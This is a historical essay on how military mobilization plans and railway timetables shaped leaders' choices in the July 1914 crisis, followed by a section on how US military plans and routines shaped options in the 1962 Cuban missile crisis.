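Even a short pause would have harmed the western plan. Count Alfred von Schlieffen, Moltke's predecessor, had intended part of the army to cross Dutch territory, but Moltke wanted to leave the Netherlands neutral so that Germany could go on trading through its ports. Two German armies therefore had to pass through a narrow gap around the Belgian fortress city of Liège, and they needed its railways intact.

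Moltke planned to seize Liège by surprise with six infantry brigades at roughly peacetime strength, without waiting for their reservists. The brigades crossed into Belgium on 4 August, the third day of mobilization, and attacked the city on the night of 5 August, before the main concentration trains were due to start on the evening of the 6th. The last forts fell on 16 August.

Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, treats the attack on Liège as preemption, with Germany apparently striking to forestall Belgian preparations to defend it. Each day of delay would have given the Belgians time to strengthen the garrison and prepare bridges and tunnels for demolition. The other great powers could in principle mobilize and then keep their armies behind the frontier while diplomats talked. Germany could do this only by giving up the surprise attack its plan relied on. Bethmann Hollweg,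 the chancellor, seems to have learned of the planned attack only on 31 July, so he conducted most of the crisis without knowing how little time mobilization would leave him.

#### Could the railways have done it?

Moltke's account appeared in 1922. General Hermann von Staabs (often spelled "Staab" in English-language books), who had served in the General Staff's railway section, took it as an insult to his profession. In 1925 he published a book of charts and timetables to show that the move east had been possible. According to Barbara Tuchman's summary in *The Guns of August* (1962), he argued that with notice on 1 August, the railways could have put four of the seven western armies on the eastern front by 15 August and left three to defend the west.

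The timetable supports him. In the first days, trains carried reservists to their depots, and a reservist from Hamburg went to the same depot whether his regiment would fight in France or in Poland. The trains that depended on the choice of front did not start until the evening of the fifth day. So on 1 August the railway officers had about five days to arrange the first trains of a new deployment, and longer to arrange the rest.

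But five days is very short when the staff normally took a year, and Staabs had years to work on his charts. There were also fewer railway lines in the east than in the west. A division that arrived in East Prussia would have needed food, ammunition and maps, but the army had stored its supplies for a campaign in Belgium and France. A timetable drawn up in 1925 can show that there was enough track, but not that tired officers would have scheduled 11,000 trains correctly in the first week of August 1914.

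The Kaiser wanted the whole army to go east, but Staabs kept three armies in the west. He had to, because France was mobilizing millions of men and the promise of its neutrality came from a single telegram. Moltke was probably right that Germany could not safely do what the Kaiser literally asked. He seems to have been wrong, or at least hasty, if he meant that no large shift to the east was possible.

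Lieutenant Colonel Wilhelm Groener, who ran the railway section in August 1914, was the obvious person to settle the point, but nothing in Moltke's account suggests that anyone asked him that evening. Groener's later writings cannot easily settle it either, because he spent much of the 1920s defending Schlieffen's plan and blaming Moltke for spoiling it. The Kaiser had a few hours, one adviser and a plan for one front, and he never put the matter to a railway expert.

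### Austria-Hungary: the army that went south first

Of these three staffs, only the Austro-Hungarian one had tried to build a choice of enemy into its plan. Its chief, General Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, knew that he might have to fight Serbia, Russia or both. His staff split the army into three groups, which Lein puts at 28 infantry divisions for the Russian front, eight for the Serbian front and a swing force of 12 that could go to either. Most of the swing force belonged to the Second Army.

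The arrangement worked only if Conrad knew soon enough whether Russia would fight. According to Rauchensteiner, he had repeatedly said that he needed to know by the fifth day of mobilization, because until then he could stop or reroute trains without losing much time. Lein puts the limit later, writing that the railway bureau had told Conrad it could switch plans at any time in the first 15 days without causing delays. But neither Conrad nor the bureau had considered having to carry out both plans at once.

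On 25 July Austria-Hungary ordered mobilization against Serbia alone. The first day of mobilization was 28 July, partly because a weekend fell in between. According to Kronenbitter (2016), in *Pre-war Military Planning (Austria-Hungary)*, the mobilization included eight of the army's 16 corps, which was too many if Russia entered the war early. The swing force was among them and began to travel south.

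By 30 July many reports of Russian mobilization were arriving, and Conrad asked the emperor, Franz Joseph, for general mobilization. The railway office asked for 24 hours to work out the consequences and, Rauchensteiner records, announced the next day that mobilization against Russia could not begin before 4 August. Conrad also wanted to stop the Second Army's trains and send them to Galicia. The railway officers told him they could not do it because the network was already near its limit and a further change might halt all traffic.

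This was only the fourth day of mobilization against Serbia, so it was within the time the railway officers had promised, whether that was five days or 15. Very little of the army had left. Rauchensteiner reports that 31 trains departed for the Balkans on 30 July and 42 the next day. The lines towards Serbia could take 112 trains a day, so the army had used less than one day's capacity in two days.

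Colonel Johann Straub, the head of the railway office, also argued that turning the troops round at this stage would split up formations, leaving one regiment of a brigade in Serbia while another was on its way to Galicia. He said it would gain nothing, because the troops would reach Galicia in time even with the detour, and the group intended for Russia had to travel first in any case. Kronenbitter, too, notes that the railways could not move the Second Army from the Balkans to Galicia until that group had gone through.

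Rauchensteiner accepts that nobody could sensibly have sent regiments home to start again after they had left with flags, flowers and brass bands. But he is certain that the railway office could have halted and redirected trains. He estimates that this would have saved at least a week and, as things turned out, much more. In the end Conrad sent only one corps and parts of another straight to Galicia. The rest of the Second Army continued south. This surprised its commander, General Eduard von Böhm-Ermolli, whom the staff had warned days earlier to be ready to move to Galicia if Russia fought.

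The railway office caused several of its own difficulties. Its officers had adjusted the deployment timetable since 1908 without rewriting it. They had not fully incorporated the changes of spring 1914, when Conrad moved the unloading areas in Galicia after the spy Alfred Redl had sold some of the mobilization plans to Russia. Rauchensteiner writes that secrecy also kept civilian railway experts out of the planning. In Germany, by contrast, each railway line's military commander had a senior civilian railway official as his deputy.

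Conrad may not have minded much when he was told that he could not turn the trains. He had long wanted to crush Serbia and still hoped to do it before the Russians were ready. On 31 July, as Rauchensteiner describes, he ordered that trains for the Balkans should go first where the two deployments conflicted. That same day, the Kaiser, the German chancellor and Moltke were all urging him or his government to concentrate against Russia. Franz Joseph also wanted Serbia beaten first, but in January 1915 he admitted that this had been a mistake.

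Conrad seems to have accepted Straub's answer. If he had needed those trains urgently, he would presumably have asked why a promise made in peacetime had lapsed on the fourth day. Kronenbitter blames the late turn to Galicia mainly on political considerations and only secondarily on the rigid timetable. The Austrian official history of the 1930s put more weight on the railways, but former Austro-Hungarian officers wrote it, and Lein thinks its account of this episode was meant to hide Conrad's responsibility.

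The Second Army therefore spent part of August near Belgrade, too briefly to decide anything there, and then travelled to Galicia through the Carpathians. Conrad opened his offensive into Russian Poland without it. His staff did not expect most of the army to arrive before September, and it joined the right of the front, although he had wanted it on the left. By then a superior Russian force had already beaten the neighbouring Third Army. Austria-Hungary lost about 350,000 men on the Russian front in less than a month. Having those 12 divisions there earlier might have reduced the defeat, but Austria-Hungary would still have faced Russia's numbers and Conrad's habit of attacking without enough artillery support.

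### A French order and a British choice

French ministers gave an order that their general disliked, and he carried it out. On 30 July the cabinet let the covering troops, who guarded the frontier while the main army assembled, take up their positions, but told them to stay about ten kilometres from the border. René Viviani, the prime minister, wanted to prevent patrols from starting a fight by accident and to show the British that France was not the aggressor.

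General Joseph Joffre, the chief of staff, disliked giving up good positions that his men might have to win back, but he did not say that this was impossible. He protested mainly about delay. On 31 July he warned the government that France would lose 15 to 20 kilometres of territory for each further day it waited to call up reservists. Ministers then allowed the full covering force to move that evening and ordered general mobilization the next afternoon. They kept the ten-kilometre rule until 2 August, when they let Joffre move his troops freely again.

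The order to keep troops ten kilometres from the frontier was easy to obey because it hardly changed the timetable. The main French armies were to get off their trains well behind the frontier, so officers could apply the order without rewriting the plan. It affected only the covering troops, many of whom could march to their new line. In places that line ran closer than ten kilometres, but the order still gave the government most of what it wanted and did little military harm.

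Britain faced its choice after entering the war. On the afternoon of 5 August, Prime Minister Herbert Asquith met ministers and senior officers to decide what to do with the British Expeditionary Force, a professional army of six infantry divisions and one cavalry division. Major-General Henry Wilson, the director of military operations, had spent years arranging with the French staff to send it to Maubeuge, near the Belgian border, on the left of the French army. According to Ham, the British plan called for about 1,000 trains, and French trains would take over at the Channel ports.

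No treaty bound Britain to follow Wilson's plan, and those at the meeting treated the matter as undecided. Sir John French, who was to command the force, suggested sending it to Antwerp to help the Belgians. The navy could not promise to protect troopships that far from the Channel, and ships could reach Antwerp only through Dutch waters. Sir Douglas Haig, a corps commander under French, wondered whether it might be better to build a larger army first. Others preferred to assemble at Amiens, much further from the Germans.

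The ministers changed the size of the force without much trouble. The meeting favoured sending all six infantry divisions, but on 6 August the cabinet decided to send four and keep two at home for the time being, mainly because it feared a German landing. Each division had its own trains and ships, so the staff could hold one back without disrupting the others' journeys.

The British force could not reach Antwerp for the moment, but it could have stopped at Amiens, which lay on the rail route from the ports to Maubeuge. Lord Kitchener, the new war minister, expected a large German sweep through Belgium and thought Maubeuge dangerously exposed. On 12 August he argued for about three hours with Sir John French, Wilson and French liaison officers that the force should assemble at Amiens instead. They told him that a change would upset the joint plan and dishearten the French, and he gave in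 after taking the question to Asquith. The force assembled near Maubeuge, met the advancing Germans at Mons on 23 August and began a long retreat the next day.

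## Did the plans of 1914 force governments into war?

Some of the generals' objections in the summer of 1914 were weaker than they sounded. The plans could still have pushed governments towards war if ministers believed the generals or had no time to look for an alternative. The British historian A. J. P. Taylor mainly blamed the plans. Derrick, in *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, quotes his verdict that war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables".

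### Taylor's war by timetable

Taylor, in *War by Timetable*, argued that the powers had meant their timetables to deter war, since a country that could mobilize quickly would be dangerous to attack. But speed depended on fixed railway schedules, so the only impressive way for a government to look resolute in a crisis was to mobilize, which was also the first step of a war. Its neighbours then mobilized too, because if they waited to find out whether it was bluffing, it might attack while their reservists were still travelling. In his view, the German plan had the worst flaw, because it went straight from mobilization to an attack. On this account, a Russian warning to Austria-Hungary could end with German troops in Belgium even though no government had set out to start a European war.

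The argument that the plans forced governments into war assumes, at each step, that leaders either did not foresee the next step or had no alternative. Even Ham, who compares sending the first train to pressing a nuclear button, adds that stopping the trains was technically possible.

Taylor's argument also does not easily explain why war didn't come before 1914. Many of the conditions that historians blame for the war already existed during the crises of 1905, 1908–09, 1911 and 1912–13, as Levy and Vasquez point out in *The Outbreak of the First World War*, and a good explanation should show why those crises did not lead to war. Railway timetables were among those conditions. In 1912 Austria-Hungary even mobilized secretly in Galicia, which horrified the Russian army when it found out, but no war followed. Germany had an eastern plan until 1913, but that plan can hardly have kept the peace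 in 1905 and 1911, because those crises were about Morocco and set Germany against France.

### Van Evera's cult of the offensive

Stephen Van Evera argues that officers wrote such plans because soldiers and politicians across Europe wrongly believed that attackers had the advantage in modern war. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, used arithmetic to argue that better firearms helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everybody fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. With guns that fire ten times a minute, their lead grows to 10,000. Foch did not account for the fact that attackers cross open ground while defenders lie in trenches.

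If attack is that powerful, a small lead in numbers or a head start of a day or two in mobilizing can decide a war. Moltke told Austria-Hungary on 30 July that every hour of delay made the situation worse. Russia's agriculture minister, Alexander Krivoshein, expected "certain catastrophe" if his country mobilized late. Leaders who thought like this had reason to start mobilizing early and in secret, which left diplomats less time.

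The same belief affected which options existed. Staff officers tend to plan only operations they consider safe. Russian officers expected Germany to join any war against Austria-Hungary, so a plan that left the German frontier open looked useless to them. Van Evera suspects they also avoided writing one because ministers might have used it. He has little direct evidence and infers this from what the officers said on related subjects. The belief also made improvising look more dangerous, because an enemy could attack a disorganized army at once.

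Russia's allies also had fewer options. Britain could not ask Russia to make only defensive preparations, because Russia's war plans were offensive and hardly any such preparations existed. The British ambassador in St Petersburg thought Britain had to either actively support Russia or lose its friendship. Van Evera thinks the British government would probably have sacrificed Russia's interests in the Balkans to keep the peace, but had no moderate request to make.

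His conclusions are more cautious than the phrase "cult of the offensive" suggests. He estimates that a state could gain at most two to four days by mobilizing first, and he considers the war preemptive only "in some modest measure". He also thinks historians overstate the importance of Russia's inflexible plans. By his account, Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of Russia's partial mobilization, before it knew of the general one. If so, even a good Russian plan for partial mobilization might not have prevented the war.

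German generals were also less sure of themselves than Van Evera's argument requires. Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, at one point thought Germany could safely mobilize two or three days after Russia and still finish first, though at other times he wanted to move early. The historians Lothar Burchardt and Stig Förster, whose work Marc Trachtenberg reviews in the forum *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), found doubts about the offensive itself. In 1905 Moltke expected that a war with France alone would be long and would exhaust both countries, and some General Staff studies concluded that the army could not surround and destroy the French. Van Evera's point about haste still holds, since a general with such doubts might want a head start all the more, but his claim that leaders expected an easy victory fits Moltke badly.

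### Trachtenberg's case for choice

Trachtenberg argued in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990) that leaders knew general mobilization would almost certainly bring war. In the 2017 essay he applies much the same reasoning to Russia's earlier preparations. Germany's plan depended on mobilizing faster than Russia, so Germany could not wait while Russia prepared. Russian ministers understood this. They hid their measures, and Trachtenberg argues that they could have acted openly if they had seen no danger. A Russian document of November 1912 recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy during such preparations. On 30 July 1914, the French urged the Russians to announce that they were slowing their preparations but to continue them anyway.

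On this view, ministers deliberately risked war because a threat that could never lead to war would not have frightened anyone into a concession. Trachtenberg therefore doubts that military measures interrupted diplomacy that was otherwise going well. Until military preparations began, hardly anyone in any capital had worked out how to satisfy Austria-Hungary while preserving Serbia's sovereignty. The danger of war made governments interested in a settlement. Even so, he calls it "largely correct" that Russia's general mobilization cut off talks that would normally have ended in agreement. He also says that blaming the military schedules has always had some appeal because it excuses the politicians in every country.

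Trachtenberg quotes General Dobrorolsky's statement that war was "already a decided thing" after the Russian ministers met on 24 July, though he thinks it may be too extreme. Tarasov found that the translations make the phrase sound more like a choice than the Russian does, so the statement is weaker evidence than it looks. This only slightly weakens Trachtenberg's case, which rests mainly on the secrecy and on what everyone knew about the German plan.

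Accepting a risk of war is also different from choosing war. A minister who makes a threat despite thinking it has a one in three chance of ending in war still hopes it will work. Trachtenberg's evidence on Russia's early measures shows this kind of gamble. To show that leaders chose war itself, he needs evidence that they still gave the order when they thought the gamble had failed.

The two scholars who replied to him in the forum thought he was too easy on Germany. The political scientist Dale Copeland argued that German leaders preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia, because they might never get as good a chance again. If he is right, the order in which countries mobilized hardly matters, and neither does the lack of smaller options, since German leaders would have rejected them. The historian Stephen Schuker agreed with much of this and added that Germany's governing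 elite was the only one that looked for an excuse to strike first.

### What Sazonov, the Tsar and Bethmann understood

These arguments can be tested against what three men knew on 29 and 30 July.

Sazonov told the German ambassador, Count Pourtalès, on 29 July that in Russia mobilization was far from the same as war, and that the Russian army could stand under arms for weeks without crossing the frontier. He was right about the Russian army, but that evening Pourtalès delivered a warning from Bethmann that further Russian measures would force Germany to mobilize, and that a European war could then hardly be avoided. Sazonov telegraphed his ambassador in Paris that Russia could only speed up its armament and assume that war was probably inevitable. When he pressed the Tsar for general mobilization the next afternoon, he knew that it would probably lead to war.

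Sazonov may have been wrong about how much time he had. Luigi Albertini, the Italian historian whose account Van Evera follows here, believed that Sazonov expected to mobilize without Germany knowing of it immediately. According to the Russian foreign ministry's record, he asked for general mobilization "as far as possible secretly". On the morning of 31 July, Pourtalès, the German ambassador, walked into the ministry holding one of the red posters calling up reservists all over the city, and caused what Albertini calls "real stupefaction". Berlin had reliable confirmation by 11:45 and ordered its own preliminary measures at one o'clock, some 19 hours after the Russian order. The secrecy may show both that the Russians knew the risk, as Trachtenberg argues, and that they hoped to gain time, as Van Evera argues.

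Sazonov had better grounds for his mistake about partial mobilization. On 27 July, Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, told the British and French ambassadors that Germany would not mobilize if Russia mobilized only in the south. Two days later he told the Russians that it would.

There is less evidence about the Tsar, but it supports the same conclusion. In November 1912, his war minister pressed for a mobilization against Austria-Hungary. The prime minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, recalled warning the Tsar that Russia's adversaries would respond with war, whatever Russia called the measure, and the Tsar dropped the idea. According to Sazonov's memoirs, the Tsar said on 30 July 1914 that agreeing to general mobilization would mean sending hundreds of thousands of Russians to their deaths. Sazonov wrote this years later and had his own role to defend. But the Tsar had replaced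 the general order with the partial one the night before, and he had little reason to do that unless he thought the general order was far more likely to bring war.

The Tsar also telegraphed the Kaiser on 31 July that it was technically impossible to stop Russia's military preparations, and that his troops would do nothing provocative while talks with Austria-Hungary continued. He may really have hoped that the armies could wait, but the German plan did not allow for a delay.

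Bethmann understood the connection between mobilization and war better than either Russian. He said that if Russia mobilized, Germany could hardly go on talking, because it had to strike immediately to have any chance of winning. At about three in the morning on 30 July, he told Vienna that Germany would not let its ally drag it into a world war, and demanded that the Austrians accept a negotiated solution. Trachtenberg thinks that the news of Russia's partial mobilization changed his mind. Van Evera puts more weight on the discovery that Britain would probably fight. Both pieces of news had reached Berlin the evening before, so the timing doesn't show which mattered more. Later that day Bethmann told the Prussian ministers that the governments had lost control and the stone had started to roll, which resembles Taylor's argument. But he had recognized the danger early enough to act on it,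 although he did not yet know how little time the planned attack on Liège would leave him.

Trachtenberg is right on the central point. All three men knew that Russian general mobilization would probably bring a European war, and the two Russians went ahead with it. Van Evera is right on a narrower but still important point, because Sazonov and Bethmann both seem to have thought they had more time than they did.

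### Levy's necessary conditions

Jack Levy's approach falls between these positions. He asks which conditions were necessary at each turning point. As Goertz and Levy explain in *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (2005), a condition was necessary if the war would not have happened without it. Levy's main candidate is German leaders' belief that Britain would stay out. Without that belief, he argues, they would not have supported Austria-Hungary. He does not think the assassination at Sarajevo was necessary. The military balance was turning against Germany, and he argues that its leaders would have created another pretext while they could still fight. In the same volume, Richard Ned Lebow draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same trend. He thinks that if Germany had got through the next three years without a war, it would have become too weak to start one.

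The table applies Levy's question to the military plans as well as to the belief about Britain. The judgements about the plans are rough and are based on the evidence above.

| Suppose that | Likely effect | Would war still have come? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany had expected Britain to fight | no German backing for Austria-Hungary, according to Levy | probably not in 1914 |
| Russia had had a sound plan for partial mobilization | the Tsar could have held general mobilization in reserve | quite possibly, if partial mobilization was enough to make Germany attack |
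| Germany had kept its eastern plan up to date | the Kaiser could have sent most of the army east | probably, but perhaps a different war |
| Germany could have mobilized without attacking Liège | armies could have faced each other while diplomats talked | uncertain |

Some contributors to the volume distrust this kind of reasoning. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth prefer to ask how much a cause raised the probability of an event. William Thompson worries that a list of necessary conditions does not show how much each one mattered. Every house fire requires oxygen, for example, but a fire investigator still needs to find out how the fire started.

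Levy's method is more useful for finding when each government's choices narrowed. Austria-Hungary narrowed its own choices when it sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on the 28th. Its army was about two weeks from being able to attack, so no timetable required the declaration. A German diplomat explained that the Austrians wanted to prevent mediation. Russia had real alternatives until the Tsar agreed to general mobilization on the afternoon of 30 July. Germany's choices narrowed most sharply the next morning, when posters announcing Russia's mobilization went up.

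Britain had no mobilization plan that restricted its choices, but it acted too late and lost its best chance to prevent war. On 31 July the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, was ready to tell France and Russia that Britain would stay out if they rejected a reasonable German proposal. Albertini thought that such a statement would have been decisive six or seven days earlier.

### Was there a Schlieffen Plan?

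Since about 2000, historians of German planning have argued mostly about whether the Schlieffen Plan existed. Terence Zuber, a retired US Army officer, started the dispute with an article in 1999 and the book *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan* (2002). Historians had treated Schlieffen's memorandum of 1905–06, which described a sweep through Belgium and around Paris, as the basis of the plan that Moltke used. Zuber pointed out that the memorandum called for some two dozen divisions that the army did not have, and concluded that Schlieffen wrote it to argue for a bigger army. In Zuber's view, the real plans aimed at battles near the frontier, after which troops could move by rail to wherever they were needed. He argued that former staff officers invented the Schlieffen Plan in the 1920s so that they could blame Moltke for failing to carry it out.

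Terence Holmes replied that Schlieffen wanted the missing divisions in case he had to march round Paris, which he hoped to avoid. Robert Foley, Annika Mombauer and Gerhard Gross showed from other documents that the General Staff did plan to go round the French fortresses through Belgium. Most specialists have sided with the critics, though many of them now accept that Moltke changed Schlieffen's ideas a good deal and had no day-by-day script for the whole campaign.

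The dispute over Zuber's argument has little bearing on what alternatives Germany's leaders had on 1 August 1914. Neither side has produced a plan for an eastern campaign that was current in 1914, and both accept that the army was to seize Liège in the first days. If Zuber is right, Moltke had more freedom after the first battles than historians used to think, but the Kaiser and Bethmann had no more freedom before those battles.

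### How far the plans caused the war

The plans did not cause the decision to fight. Austria-Hungary's leaders wanted to crush Serbia, and Russia's leaders would not allow it. Germany's leaders backed Austria-Hungary partly because they feared the growing strength of Russia, which planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 percent in four years. These motives did not come from timetables, so Taylor's claim is wrong if it means that schedules forced unwilling and uncomprehending statesmen into war.

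He was closer to the truth about time. Germany needed to take Liège quickly and was racing Russian mobilization, so on 31 July it gave Russia only 12 hours to stop its preparations. Grey made his most useful offer that same day. Another week might have helped, but only if somebody had used it to work out terms for Serbia, which nobody had done in the month since the assassination.

The plans also removed intermediate steps. Russia's generals would not support any threat smaller than general mobilization, and Germany could not guard its frontiers without also invading its neighbours. Each government could show it was serious only by taking steps that brought war closer. This constraint matters most for leaders like the Tsar, who asked for a smaller measure and tried to keep to it, and much less for the German leaders if, as Copeland thinks, they wanted the continental war anyway.

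The plans probably affected the size of the war more than whether it happened. Van Evera thinks that a limited German plan for the east might have confined the war to eastern Europe. That assumes France would have stayed out, which is doubtful given its alliance with Russia. But Germany would have had no need to invade Belgium, and that invasion united a divided British cabinet behind war.

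## How did plans and routines shape the Cuban missile crisis?

On 16 October 1962, aides showed President Kennedy photographs of Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. For thirteen days he and a group of advisers looked for a way to get the missiles out without starting a war. On 22 October he formally named the group the Executive Committee, or ExComm, and announced a naval blockade. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

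Allison based his 1969 and 1971 accounts on published sources and interviews with participants. He did not know that Kennedy had secretly recorded many of the meetings. Archives have since released the recordings and many military files, which support some of his examples and overturn others.

One of Allison's examples was the date of the photographs. On 4 October officials agreed to send a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, over western Cuba, but the flight that found the missiles took place ten days later. Allison blamed the delay mainly on a quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force over whose pilots should fly. Max Holland's *The "Photo Gap" That Delayed Discovery of Missiles in Cuba* (2005) puts more weight on an earlier decision. In September, after U-2s had run into trouble over Soviet and Chinese territory, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy,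 pressed for flights that kept away from Cuban air defences. Cloud then delayed the flights further. Senior officials' political caution therefore caused much of the delay, although the agencies did quarrel.

### The plans for attacking Cuba

US Atlantic Command, the combatant command responsible for Cuba, had three main operation plans (OPLANs). According to Weapons and Warfare, OPLAN 312 was an air strike, 314 was an invasion, and 316 was an invasion with less time to prepare. Planners had resumed work after April 1961, when CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs and were defeated. According to the Marine Corps Association's *U.S. Marines, Cuba, and the Invasion that Never Was*, the planners were especially concerned about reports of Soviet-made tanks and a Cuban army of more than 75,000.

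The two invasion plans offered a choice between speed and initial strength. In the versions described in an early 1962 document published by The Black Vault, OPLAN 314 would land troops by sea and air together within 18 days of the order. OPLAN 316 could start with paratroops after five days, but the rest of the force would arrive more gradually.

On 16 October the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services and their chairman, lengthened the planned interval between the first air attacks and the landing from five days to seven, so that paratroops and Marines could arrive together and the defenders could not beat them one at a time. Kennedy wanted a shorter interval. On the 21st the services were told to get it back to five days, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*. Four days later the Army chief, General Earle Wheeler,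 reported that shipping and loading made this impossible. Kennedy may have contributed to the problem himself. He had refused to let the military requisition merchant ships or call up reserves because he wanted to avoid signalling an invasion, according to Poole's *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy*, the Pentagon's official history.

By 25 October the Joint Chiefs could give Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, fairly exact lead times. Forces needed two hours' notice to attack the air-defence missile sites, twelve hours' notice for a full air attack and seven days' notice for an invasion. A planning memorandum in the Avalon Project lists 24 to 36 destroyers and a carrier task force for a blockade, 450 to 500 aircraft for the air strike, and about 32,000 troops for the first stage of a fast assault.

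### Why the small air strike grew

Kennedy wanted a small strike before anyone had described the plans to him in detail. On the recording of the first meeting, he says the United States will certainly take out the missiles, and he treats anything larger as a question for later. His civilian advisers called the small strike "surgical". That evening McNamara asked the Chiefs to analyse five sizes of attack, and officers worked through the night to estimate the number of sorties, or flights by individual aircraft.

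| Targets | Sorties, first estimate |
|---|---|
| Medium-range missile sites and nuclear storage | 52 |
| Those, plus MiG-21 fighters and IL-28 bombers | 104 |
| Those, plus other aircraft, air-defence missiles, coastal missiles and missile boats | 194 |
| All significant military targets, except those for an invasion | 474 |
| Everything necessary to prepare an invasion | 2,002 |

The estimates left out the aircraft that would protect the bombers, attack the air defences and photograph the damage. A few days later the staff had to raise them substantially, and General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman, was furious because the White House already had the old ones. "You are defeating yourselves with your own cleverness, gentlemen," he said. Poole suggests that someone may have kept the two smallest figures low to make those options more appealing to the civilians.

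On 16 October the Joint Chiefs agreed that they would rather do nothing than attack only the medium-range missiles, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. That afternoon they also agreed that an attack should cover all significant military targets, according to the JFK Library. They argued that if the first attack spared the MiGs and the IL-28s, those aircraft could bomb Florida, the US base at Guantánamo in Cuba, or the troops gathering to invade. To prevent that, the planners had to target airfields too, and to protect the attacking aircraft they had to target air-defence sites.

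Allison wrote in 1969 that nobody carefully examined a surgical strike on the missiles in the first week of the crisis. In his account, the Air Force started from an existing plan for massive action against Cuba and produced an attack that was sure to succeed. Its targets included the artillery opposite Guantánamo, in deference to the Navy. US manuals classed the missiles as "mobile", so officers assumed that they would have to bomb widely. In the second week, a closer look showed that crews would need six days to move and reassemble a missile, and the surgical strike became a real option.

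The records show that the Joint Chiefs began with a long target list and never gave it up. On 27 October they approved figures of 168 sorties for disabling six missile sites and 508 for destroying all offensive weapons. They were still "completely opposed" to the smaller attack.

But the small strike got more attention than Allison claimed. The staff estimated its size on the first night, and Kennedy and his advisers discussed it repeatedly that week. The officers who objected to it worried more about the aircraft it would leave alone, and about missiles that nobody had found, than about whether the missiles could move.

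### What Sweeney told Kennedy on 21 October

Kennedy chose the blockade on Saturday 20 October. The next morning he summoned General Walter Sweeney, who would have directed the air strike, and went through the plan for it again.

McNamara's notes, available as Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), record Sweeney's plan. He would send about eight aircraft against each of five air-defence sites and have 12 cover each of three MiG airfields, which would take about 100 sorties with replacements. Six more aircraft would attack each of the 32 to 36 missile launchers at the known sites. McNamara recorded that the attack on the missiles would take about 250 sorties, or 500 if it also destroyed the MiGs and IL-28s. It is unclear from the notes whether the 250 includes the first 100. Taylor told the Chiefs that afternoon that Sweeney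 needed "an additional 150 planes" for the missiles, which suggests that it does.

Sweeney was certain that the strike would be "successful" but did not expect it to destroy every known missile. Allison credited him with the famous estimate of 90 percent, but McNamara's notes record Taylor as saying, "The best we can offer you is to destroy 90% of the known missiles."

The success rate counted only known missiles. The Americans had located about 30 and assumed that there were 48. If the strike destroyed 27 of the 30, it would leave three known missiles and 18 that nobody had found, so the true success rate would be about 56 percent. CIA officials thought that only eight to 12 missiles were operational, so many of the survivors could not have fired quickly. But the operational missiles needed a final countdown of only 20 to 40 minutes. The first wave of aircraft would give ten minutes' warning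 and the second wave 40, so a crew that survived the first wave might launch before the second arrived.

Others who heard the estimate recorded it differently. John McCone, the director of central intelligence, wrote in the CIA's *Memorandum of Meeting with the President, Attorney General, Secretary McNamara, General Taylor* that Taylor and McNamara could not promise to destroy all the missiles and "indicated a 90 per cent probability". In the notes of the Chiefs' meeting, Taylor asks about the chances of getting the known targets, and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force answers "90 percent." These versions can imply very different odds. If each of 30 missiles had an independent 90 percent chance of being hit, the chance of hitting all of them would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. In that case, a president who took "90 percent" to mean the chance of destroying every missile would have greatly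 overestimated the odds of complete success.

According to Allison, the estimate that an air strike could destroy at most 90 percent of the known missiles was false, because a study in the second week of the crisis made a surgical strike look feasible. But given what was known on 21 October, the estimate was if anything too optimistic. Some missiles had not been found, and better information about how crews moved the missiles would not have located the missing ones.

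Sweeney's briefing changed Kennedy's idea of an air strike. On October 20, Kennedy had wanted any strike to hit only the missile sites. After the briefing, he agreed that it should probably hit the aircraft too, and Taylor reported him as saying that they would "do the whole job." If constraint is measured against what a leader wanted before hearing the options, the briefing constrained Kennedy.

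The Air Force's inability to promise 100 percent success cannot by itself explain the blockade, because Kennedy had already chosen it. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, disliked the idea of the United States launching a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor. The president expected the Soviets to respond to an attack on Cuba by taking West Berlin. On October 20, McNamara argued that a blockade would cause the least trouble with allies and avoid a sudden move that might lead to general war, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026). A guarantee of complete success would have made an air strike more tempting, but these objections would have remained.

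### How ExComm reshaped the blockade

The Navy could offer a blockade quickly because it already had the ships at sea, its crews knew how to stop and board merchant vessels, and it needed no foreign bases or reserves. On the night of 18 October the Chiefs received orders to draft a plan, and Taylor gave the job to Admiral George Anderson, the chief of naval operations. *Cordon of Steel* (Utz, 1993) quotes Kennedy as telling Anderson that it looked as though this was up to the Navy, and Anderson as replying that the Navy would not let him down. The blockade began at ten in the morning on the 24th, with two cruisers and 18 destroyers.

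Anderson had argued against the blockade. He told McNamara that it was too late for one because the missiles were already in Cuba, and that it would bring a confrontation with the Soviet Union instead of with Cuba. The Chiefs wanted a complete blockade together with an air attack. When Taylor told them that the State Department favoured stopping only offensive weapons, LeMay said, "It would be pure disaster to try that."

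Kennedy chose the selective blockade anyway. He called it a quarantine, partly so that he could escalate to a full blockade later. The list of forbidden cargoes covered missiles, bombers, warheads and their equipment, but not oil. He waited for the Organization of American States, which voted 19 to 0 to recommend action. The fleet's orders told captains to signal first, then fire across the bow, and only then damage a part such as the rudder, with as little loss of life as possible.

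ExComm also picked the first ship to board. The *Marucla* was registered in Lebanon, had a Greek crew and was sailing under a Soviet charter, so the Navy could show that it was serious without boarding a Soviet ship. A boarding party searched it on 26 October and let it go.

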